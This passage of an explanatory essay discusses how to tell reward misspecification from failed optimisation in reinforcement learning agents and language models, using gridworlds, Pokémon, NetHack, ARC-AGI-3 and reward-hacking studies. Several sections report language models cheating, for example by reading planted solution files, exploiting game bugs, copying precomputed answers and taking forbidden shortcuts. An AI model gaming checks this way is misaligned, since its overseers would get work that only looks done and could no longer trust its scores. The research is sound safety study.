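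The models may have started in this trap. Before training they averaged between −2 and −8 points, which suggests that most of their episodes ended within a few steps. Training improved the smaller models only slightly. One of the three 14-billion-parameter runs learned to reach the goal and earned about 45 points, with the same reward and algorithm as the others. That run and the zero-shot scores show that proper play earns a far higher return than drowning.

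The reward ranks drowning above harmless wandering, which a designer might well dislike. But this misranks two bad strategies, and the best strategy still ranks first. A penalty for entering the water would make an agent less likely to get stuck on drowning, without changing what an ideal player does.

### Cheating when the game is hard

A model in the gridworlds can only move, but one with access to files may also find the answer written down. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) added a mock filesystem to a collection of text games and planted opportunities to cheat in it. In some games a file contains the solution. In others the game's code has an exploitable bug, or a file reveals or alters an opponent's instructions. Software flags each time a model uses one of these opportunities, so nobody has to judge its intentions from a transcript.

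Five models each played Wordle, the Tower of Hanoi and a sliding-tile puzzle ten times at each of five difficulty levels. Most of the models cheated more often as the games got harder.

Models may cheat more in hard games because they gain more by doing so. Suppose a model wins an easy game honestly 95% of the time and a hard one 30% of the time, and reading the answer guarantees a win. Cheating then raises its chance of winning by 5 percentage points in the easy game and by 70 in the hard one. A perfect player would gain nothing from cheating in either. The scoring has the same flaw in every case, but a player gains more from exploiting it when honest play is more likely to lose.

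However, weak play alone does not predict cheating. In a wider test of 12 models on 21 games, Gemma 4 31B won the smallest share of its honest games, about 40%, and had one of the lowest cheating rates, 9%. GLM-5.1 won 57% of its honest games and cheated in 26% of its runs.

Some of the recorded cheating may also be accidental. In the Tower of Hanoi, the planted bug lets a player put a larger disk on a smaller one, which a weak player may do by mistake. GPT-5.4-mini and Gemma 4 31B triggered bugs in 40% and 36% of runs, yet never used any of the other three kinds of cheat. Roth and colleagues accept that a less capable model may trigger a bug inadvertently, but they believe that much of the cheating is deliberate, because some models acknowledged the rules in their reasoning before breaking them.

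Roth and colleagues base their other argument on repeated play. They let three models play ten games of Wordle in a row and remember the earlier ones. A model often needed several games to find the solution file, but once it had cheated it nearly always cheated again. Roth and colleagues call this "addictive", but a simpler explanation is that finding the file takes exploration, while using it again takes almost none. The models were not retrained between games, so they must have learned the trick from their own record of play.

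Explicitly forbidding hacks reduced cheating in all five models but did not eliminate it, so ambiguity about what the task allowed was part of the cause. Telling a model that its existence depended on winning made little difference, and Claude and Gemini cheated less under that pressure.

Roth and colleagues did not train any models, so their results do not show whether a training reward had encouraged the habit. Thaman (2026) provides evidence on this in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, using office-like tasks to compare two models built on the same base. DeepSeek-V3, which learned mainly from examples, took forbidden shortcuts in 0.6% of cases, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned by reinforcement, did so in 13.9%. The models' later training also differed in other ways, so the comparison cannot isolate reinforcement learning as the cause.

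The models could often have solved Thaman's tasks without the shortcut. In one task, OpenAI's o3 had to extract certain entries from a log, which takes about eight steps. It found a file of precomputed answers and copied them in two steps, which earned the same full marks as doing the extraction. When Thaman removed access to such files, o3 solved the task honestly. Across the benchmark, closing loopholes of this kind cut the exploit rate by 88% without lowering the success rate.

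### Long games

Pokémon Red has no running score, which makes it useful for distinguishing bad play from a bad reward. Anthropic's Claude models have played it on a livestream for more than a year, working from a prompt. Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay* describes an early run that got stuck in an endless loop of bad decisions because the model did not recognise it had to talk to a particular character.

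Later models got much further and then got stuck for longer. According to the blog post *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 spent more than 50,000 reasoning steps in one office building. It needed a key card that was lying on the floor, but it treated items on the ground as worthless and usually failed to notice them. Later, in a mansion, it spent 112,000 steps failing to work out which switches opened which barriers.

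Nothing rewarded the model for searching the same floors again, so these loops can't be reward hacking. They are failures to see, remember or infer, which can be hard to tell apart. The post attributes Opus 4.6's months in the final cave to its inability to see the floor switches it had to push boulders onto. A reader who had followed the run replied that the model could see the switches but dismissed them as decoration, and that it once deleted a useful note about what they looked like.

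Claude Opus 4.7 finished the game in May 2026. It could see the switches, and it seemed quicker to notice that it was stuck and try something else. But it also repeatedly left dungeons it could have solved, and once went to fetch a light for a dark tunnel even though the harness already marked the squares it could walk on. Opus 4.5 had the opposite habit, and *Claude Plays Pokemon Opus 4.5 Follow-up* credits its eventual progress to sheer persistence. Both ways of exploring waste time in some situations.

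The livestream is not a controlled comparison, because its developer kept changing the harness. Opus 4.7 could zoom in on the screen, store screenshots and press more buttons per turn than earlier models.

Newer models need less help. *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased* (2026) discusses Anthropic's claim that Claude Fable 5 beat the related game Pokémon FireRed from screen images alone. Under similar conditions, the best models in an earlier benchmark completed 0.48% of their games. Memory of published guides accounts for part of the improvement, because a model that remembers a walkthrough avoids much of the exploration that defeats an agent starting from nothing. *The Brave Wanderer* (2026), by the same blogger, notes that Fable 5 wrote down the name of an item 141 turns before the game showed it.

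In NetHack, the best programs of 2021 stayed near the surface and never came close to winning. Kenny (2026), in *An LLM Beat NetHack*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra won the game on 21 September 2026, after 37,140 turns. This was its third attempt, and the first had come close. In January, after watching other models struggle, Kenny had thought that a win would require a carefully handcrafted harness, but Astra wrote its own. Astra had access to the game's source code, and a single win doesn't establish a success rate. The win does show that a program can now earn the return that the 2021 programs missed.

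ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of 135 small games made specifically for it, so guides are no help. Players get no instructions and have to work out both the controls and the goal. Every leading model scored below 1% when the benchmark launched in 2026, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays to find out why the two models failed. The models usually noticed what an action did but could not turn this into a rule for the whole game. They also mistook new games for familiar ones. For example, GPT-5.5 played one game as if it were Breakout when the task was to combine keys.

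Opus 4.7 solved the first level of another game in 37 actions while misunderstanding what a click did, and its success seemed to confirm that misunderstanding. On the second level, which required pushing shapes into place, it kept clicking each target and never recovered. The agents in the Invest game that walked to a corner to collect their payout behaved similarly. In both cases, the reward followed the behaviour but did not depend on the part the agent had focused on.

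A few months later these failures had disappeared from the strongest models. ARC Prize's *Results* lists scores of 7.78% for GPT-5.6 and 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, then 99.95% for GPT-6 in September and 100% for GPT-6.2 in November. Cheaper models still do badly. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.82% in October.

Part of the jump came from the harness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% in the standard harness, which lets the model keep only its own notes, and 99.9% in one that also preserves its earlier reasoning. Even 62.7% is far above the 0.43% that GPT-5.5 scored in the same harness. With its reasoning preserved, Astra also needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. The games still reward the same thing, so the earlier models had failed at playing them, much as the first agents had failed at Atari Tennis.

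### Systematic and erratic errors

A model that plays badly may make the same mistake every time or a different one on each attempt. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of a model's error is of each kind by giving it the same task at least 30 times. They split the error into

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance},$$

where bias is the distance between the model's average result and the right one, and variance is the scatter around that average.

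Their coding tasks make this concrete. Suppose a program has to pass a test, and the model's programs pass it in a share $p$ of attempts. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the average squared error is $1-p$, and it splits into

$$1 - p = (1-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

At $p = 0.2$, the systematic part is 0.64 and the erratic part is 0.16, or 20% of the total. Hägele and colleagues call this erratic share "error-incoherence". For a single test, it always equals $p$. Over many tests, it is roughly the chance that a new attempt would pass a test that the previous attempt failed.

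The erratic share is therefore useful for diagnosis, because a model that succeeds on a second try evidently has the ability. But a rise in this share can be misread as an increase in scatter. If the model improves from $p = 0.2$ to $p = 0.8$, its erratic share rises from 20% to 80% only because the systematic error has shrunk, while the scatter stays the same.

A model can repeatedly fail at a game despite having the skill to play it, so repeated failure is weaker evidence about ability than repeated success. GPT-6 Astra, for example, did far better on the same ARC-AGI-3 games when ARC Prize used a harness that preserved the model's earlier reasoning.

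Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on exam questions, coding and questions about AI safety. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the more erratic its errors were. Among attempts at the same coding task, those with more actions than usual also had a larger share of erratic errors, though their average score was about the same. Larger Qwen3 models were less erratic than smaller ones on easy questions, but on the hardest questions the share of erratic errors stayed level or rose with model size, though these results were quite noisy.

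This suggests that many failures in long games will be accidents that a second attempt might avoid. The models date from 2025, though, and GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show that a newer model can act consistently over a long sequence of moves. Hägele and colleagues also chose tasks in which they saw no meaningful misspecification. Where an objective is faulty, they expect it to cause most of a very capable model's errors, because other sources of error shrink as models improve.

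They divide the bias into the gap between the model's average behaviour and its training objective, and the gap between that objective and what the designer intended. These correspond to optimisation failure and misspecification, so a systematic error could come from either. The models that looped in Boat Race and those that drowned in Island Navigation both repeated their mistakes, but only those that looped were earning nearly all the available reward.

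Training fresh copies with different random seeds revealed this difference, since one of the three 14-billion-parameter models learned to reach the goal. Replaying the game with the same trained model would not have revealed it, because a model that has learned to drown will drown on most attempts.

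## Arguments that the two explanations cannot be separated

Every diagnosis so far has compared returns under a written reward. This comparison only makes sense if one can judge the reward separately from the training and say what proper play is. Four arguments challenge the method or its usefulness. None refutes it, but some limit what it can establish.

### Proxies as a crutch for weak learners

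Designers often choose a proxy because their agents could not learn from the real objective. The NetHack competition used the score because no program could win, and the Dota 2 team rewarded agents for gold because victories came too late to learn from quickly. A perfect optimiser would not need a proxy, so one could argue that misspecified rewards are themselves a product of weak optimisation, which would leave failed optimisation as the only explanation.

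Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, gave this idea a precise form, which Bratman, Singh and colleagues, in *Strong Mitigation*, call the optimal reward problem. Suppose a designer scores everything an agent does in its lifetime with a function $F$ and has to choose the reward $r$ that the agent will learn from. The best choice is

$$r^*_A = \arg\max_{r \in \mathcal{R}_A} \; \mathbb{E}_{M \sim P}\; \mathbb{E}_{h \sim \langle A(r),\, M\rangle}\,[F(h)].$$

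Here $A$ is the agent, $M$ is an environment drawn from the range $P$ that the agent may face, and $h$ is the history that results when $A$ learns in $M$ from the reward $r$. The set $\mathcal{R}_A$ contains the rewards the designer could use, including one equal to the designer's own score $F$. The best reward therefore never does worse than $F$, and for a limited agent it can do much better. The discount factor is part of $A$, not $F$, so if discounting makes circling worth more than a distant prize, the circling is due to the agent under this framework.

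In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated bird in a grid of three dead-end corridors, each three squares long. A worm lies at the end of one corridor. When the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two. The bird sees a worm only when it is on the same square. It learns a model of its world and plans with it, but the model uses only the bird's current observation, so the bird can't keep track of which ends it has checked. The designer wants it to eat as many worms as possible in 10,000 steps.

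| Training reward | Weight on eating | Weight on novelty | Worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer's own | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| None (random moves) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best one found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

The novelty term is $1 - 1/c$, where $c$ is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same situation. Without this term, the bird got stuck because its model predicted food where it had eaten before, but no worm could appear there until the bird had eaten somewhere else.

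Under the designer's reward, random moves earned more than 50 times as much as the trained bird, so the bird's behaviour was an optimisation failure. The designers fixed it with a new reward that would be wrong for a perfect optimiser. The grid has 45 combinations of square and action. An agent that cycles through all of them earns $0.989 \times (1 - 1/45)$, or about 0.967 a step, before it eats anything. An agent that only travels between the ends of the corridor and eats uses about 20 combinations and, by a rough count, earns at most 0.96 a step, including worms. A perfect optimiser would therefore bump into walls to add variety.

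In Singh and colleagues' other experiment, two boxes hold food, and an opened box takes ten steps on average to close and refill. Agents rewarded only for eating mostly fell into a more familiar degenerate strategy, loitering beside one box until it closed. The best reward also favoured opening boxes, and agents given it ran back and forth between the two and ate more. The researchers note that with enough time and a suitable algorithm, a simple reward for eating would also have led to the best policy. The loitering therefore came from learning too slowly for the agents' short lifetimes.

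They also explain why potential-based shaping is of limited use to such agents. Its influence fades as learning continues. It preserves the optimal policy, but this doesn't help the bird, which cannot work out that policy from what it observes and has to keep exploring all its life.

In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) let a simulated bird see the worm it was hunting and varied how many steps ahead it could plan. With no planning, the bird moved at random under any reward. With eight or more steps of planning, it could foresee a meal from every square, and no reward did better than the designer's own. Between these extremes, a different reward helped, in some cases as much as two extra steps of planning. They conjecture that unbounded agents never need a reward different from the designer's, and the argument about proxies requires this to be true.

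Language models show a similar dependence on the learner. Developers often train them on the scores of a reward model, a second network that stands in for human judgement. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that training is slow if the scores barely differ among the answers the language model is likely to give. The time needed for a fixed improvement grows at least as fast as $V^{-1/3}$, where $V$ is the variance of those scores, so a thousandfold smaller variance raises this lower bound tenfold. Training can be this slow even when the reward model ranks every answer correctly.

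Their experiments used one reward model as the "true" reward, in place of people, and others as proxies. Training on a less accurate proxy improved the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself, at least for the first couple of passes through the data. With longer training on a proxy, the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. The best proxy also differed from one language model to another.

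This shows that a training reward can differ from the designer's goal for a good reason, and that a reward that suits one learner may not suit another. But the two diagnoses remain distinct, because even though designers write proxies to make up for the weakness of learners, comparing returns still shows whether a particular strategy earns more under a particular proxy. In the bird's case, the comparison gives a different answer for each of the two rewards.

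Designers also misspecify rewards when they don't need a proxy. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues asked 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning to train an agent in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and the aim is to spend as many steps as possible not hungry. Every available algorithm could learn from a reward based only on whether the agent was hungry, but 97% of the participants also rewarded or penalised other things, and 53% submitted a reward whose best policy was wrong in at least one layout of the grid.

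Booth and colleagues checked each reward with value iteration, which computes a nearly optimal policy from the known rules of the game. They counted the steps on which an agent following that policy was not hungry. This is a return comparison in practice, and it rules out poor training as a cause because the policy is not learned by trial and error.

One participant set the reward at −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for hungry only, −0.35 for thirsty only and 1 for neither. The best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and drink forever, which earns 0.3 points a step. If the food is nine moves away, an agent that sets off has a 39% chance of arriving before it gets thirsty, and it loses a point for every step it spends hungry and thirsty. Most participants likewise chose their numbers by ranking how good each situation was, and overlooked how rewards add up over time.

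Depending on its size, a bonus for drinking can either correct an optimisation failure or misspecify the objective. In the original version of this grid, Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 rewards, and all those that outperformed the best reward based on hunger alone penalised thirst. A hungry agent did best when being thirsty as well reduced its reward by 0.04 points a step. Some other rewards made drinking so attractive that the agent neglected to eat.

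### Who decides what is degenerate

Designers can rarely write down everything they want. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) assumes this in its formal model, where the designer's preferences are a reward $r^*$ that is too complex to specify exactly, so the agent optimises an approximation $\hat r$. If nobody can state $r^*$, then calling a strategy "degenerate" may only express an observer's opinion.

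Krakovna and colleagues come close to conceding that the two explanations cannot be separated. In one of their examples, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block upside down instead. Krakovna and colleagues place this at one end of a spectrum of unexpected solutions, with AlphaGo's Move 37 at the other, and write that "we don't have an objective way to distinguish between them". They add that for researchers who only want to test a learning algorithm, such a trick is a good sign, because it shows that the algorithm can find new ways to achieve the stated objective.

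Leike and colleagues raise the same difficulty from the agent's side, asking how an agent in Boat Race could know that stepping back and forth is not as valid a way to earn reward as driving round the track. In another of their games, an agent has to water tomatoes and receives reward for each one that looks watered. It can put a bucket over its head, which makes all the tomatoes look watered. Leike and colleagues ask how the agent should know that this isn't an ingenious solution, as turning on a sprinkler would be.

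Intent matters to the diagnosis, but less than this argument suggests. Suppose the designer of the Atari Tennis agent had wanted a player that stands still. The game's points would then have been the wrong reward, since winning earns 24 and standing still earns 0, and the agent would have done what its designer wanted only because training failed. Without knowing what the designer wanted, we can still establish that the agent earned about 24 points less than it could have.

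Calling the reward misspecified requires more, because someone has to say which of two strategies they prefer, but this is far less than a full statement of intent. OpenAI's researchers could not have listed everything they wanted from a boat race, but they could say they would rather the boat finished the course.

Leike and colleagues' questions also point to a real difference between the two diagnoses. The Boat Race agent could not have learned from its reward that it was meant to race, because racing and moving back and forth earn the same reward. It would have needed other information, such as a demonstration or a person's feedback. The Tennis agent could have learned from the reward alone that winning points is better than standing still, if it had won any.

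The argument does show that "degenerate" is not a neutral description. A reward that is satisfactory for someone testing an algorithm can be misspecified for someone who needs the blocks stacked, even with the same agent. Booth and colleagues could check their participants' rewards so cleanly because they had fixed the aim in advance, and they point out that a measure of the aim is itself hard to specify for many tasks.

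### Training that steers around a loophole

In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that changing how an agent learns can make a large difference to hacking even while the loophole stays open, which implies that the reward is not the whole explanation. They argue that hacking arises more fundamentally from updates that drift off course than from imperfect reward design.

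In one experiment, researchers trained a language model with 3 billion parameters on mathematics problems whose prompts contained a loophole. The proxy reward counted answers obtained through the loophole, and the true reward came from a test without it. In ordinary training, the proxy reward rose to nearly 0.9 within about 50 steps, while the true reward eventually fell to zero.

To see what had changed inside the model, they subtracted its original parameters from its current ones and extracted the main direction of the change in each weight matrix. They compared the directions at steps 20 and 80. A value of 1 would mean the parameters were still moving the same way. The average was around 0.8 in a run without hacking and roughly 0.2 lower in a run with hacking, where a few layers fell below 0.1.

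Their remedy first trains the model briefly on clean data with supervised learning. They record the main directions in which this moves the parameters, then allow reinforcement learning to change the model only along those directions. They compare this with two existing methods, one that penalises large or unstable gradients and another, called SAM, that favours solutions that still work well after small changes to the parameters.

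| Training method | Highest true reward | After one epoch | After two epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.00 |
| Gradient regularisation | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| SAM | 0.525 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| One trusted direction | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Five trusted directions | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| Ten trusted directions | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

An epoch is one pass through the training problems, or about 95 steps if the published batch size counts answers, so the last column describes the model near step 190. Deng and colleagues, who call their study preliminary, report that models restricted to five or ten directions remained free of hacking until step 200, which is hardly any later. The model restricted to one direction remained free of it for all 400 steps. The method certainly delays hacking, but the figures for five and ten directions don't show that it prevents hacking.

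The results do not refute misspecification, because cheating still earned more, at about 0.9, than the best honest performance in the study, at 0.541. Solving every problem correctly could have matched the reward from cheating, but this model was far from able to do that. Language models that cheat more on harder games may be in a similar position. To refute misspecification, someone would have to show that honest solving within the model's ability earned more proxy reward than the loophole did.

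The restriction works by keeping the optimiser away from a policy that scores higher on the written reward. In effect, Deng and colleagues deliberately cause an optimisation failure, as early stopping also does, and the reward itself stays faulty. The trusted directions also come from clean examples of the task, which give the training process information about the designers' wishes that the reward left out. Part of the repair is therefore a better specification, supplied through the optimiser.

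Whether drift causes hacking is less certain. A model that stops learning mathematics and starts learning to exploit a prompt would presumably change in a new direction anyway, so the drift could be a consequence of the hacking. The success of the restriction is some evidence that the direction matters, but confining a model to a few directions also limits what it can learn in general. Restricting training to the same number of randomly chosen directions would help separate these effects.

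The study shows that the reward alone does not determine whether or when a model finds a loophole, and the NetHack agent that hallucinated the Oracle is further evidence of this. That is a reason not to predict behaviour from the reward alone, but it is not an objection to the return comparison, which only shows which strategy the reward favours. A full account of a case also has to explain how training reached that strategy or missed it.

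### Whether the cause matters for safety

A car that stops on a motorway ramp is dangerous whether its designers chose the wrong reward or trained it badly. Testers would look for the same behaviour in both cases and keep the car off the road. On this view, the cause interests researchers but does not affect safety.

Leike and colleagues give a reason to disagree. They call robustness problems self-correcting because the agent has an incentive to overcome only these problems. They therefore suggest that safety research should give faulty rewards higher priority. If they are right, better learning algorithms will gradually remove optimisation failures but leave misspecified rewards.

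The experiments in "AI Safety Gridworlds" show that the incentive is not always enough. In one game, the agent earns 50 points for reaching a piece of gold and can pick up 5 more by drinking whisky on the way. After drinking, it moves at random 90% of the time and takes far longer to reach the gold. Rainbow, one of the two algorithms tested, learned to drink. Its update rule values each situation as if the agent will act perfectly from then on, so the estimate includes the 5 points but leaves out the delay caused by the random moves. The same system learned to avoid the whisky when it used a different update rule, Sarsa, which takes the agent's actual behaviour into account.

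The reward favoured staying sober in both cases, but only the second learner could detect this. More practice would not help the first, because its method of estimating value is at fault. An incentive also fails if an agent must go through worse strategies to reach the better one, as was the case for the Tennis agents.

The incentive also works only during training and in the situations that training includes. Leike and colleagues trained agents to cross a lake of lava by a bridge, then moved the bridge by one square. The two algorithms they tested averaged −72.5 and −78.5 points in the altered game, where reaching the goal is worth 50. Some agents ran straight into the lava. A more robust agent would have earned more, but these agents had finished learning, and a real robot might be destroyed by its first mistake before it could learn from it.

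Optimisation failures are usually corrected by people. Researchers saw agents score zero in Atari Tennis, knew that higher scores were possible and spent years building better algorithms. Developers readily notice a low score because they are trying to raise it. A faulty reward produces a high score, which looks like success until someone watches the agent, as happened with the StarCraft agents that ran away from the battle while their rewards were rising. The claim is therefore more convincing about developers than about agents, and it depends on how closely developers watch. In a boat race anyone can spot the fault within seconds, but an exploit that resembles good work could go unnoticed for much longer.

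The other half of the claim, that agents never correct a faulty reward, holds for agents that take the written reward as final. Leike and colleagues discuss other designs. In one, the agent treats the reward as evidence of what its designer meant and asks a person when the meaning is unclear, so it has a reason to look for faults. In others, the agent learns its reward from demonstrations or feedback, though it can still exploit small errors in the learned reward in situations where it received too little feedback.

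The cause of a degenerate strategy matters for safety even without a strict rule about self-correction, because better training can fix an optimisation failure but makes an agent exploit a faulty reward more efficiently. A developer who mistakes a faulty reward for poor training will see the score rise after each improvement to the training and conclude that it is fixing the problem.
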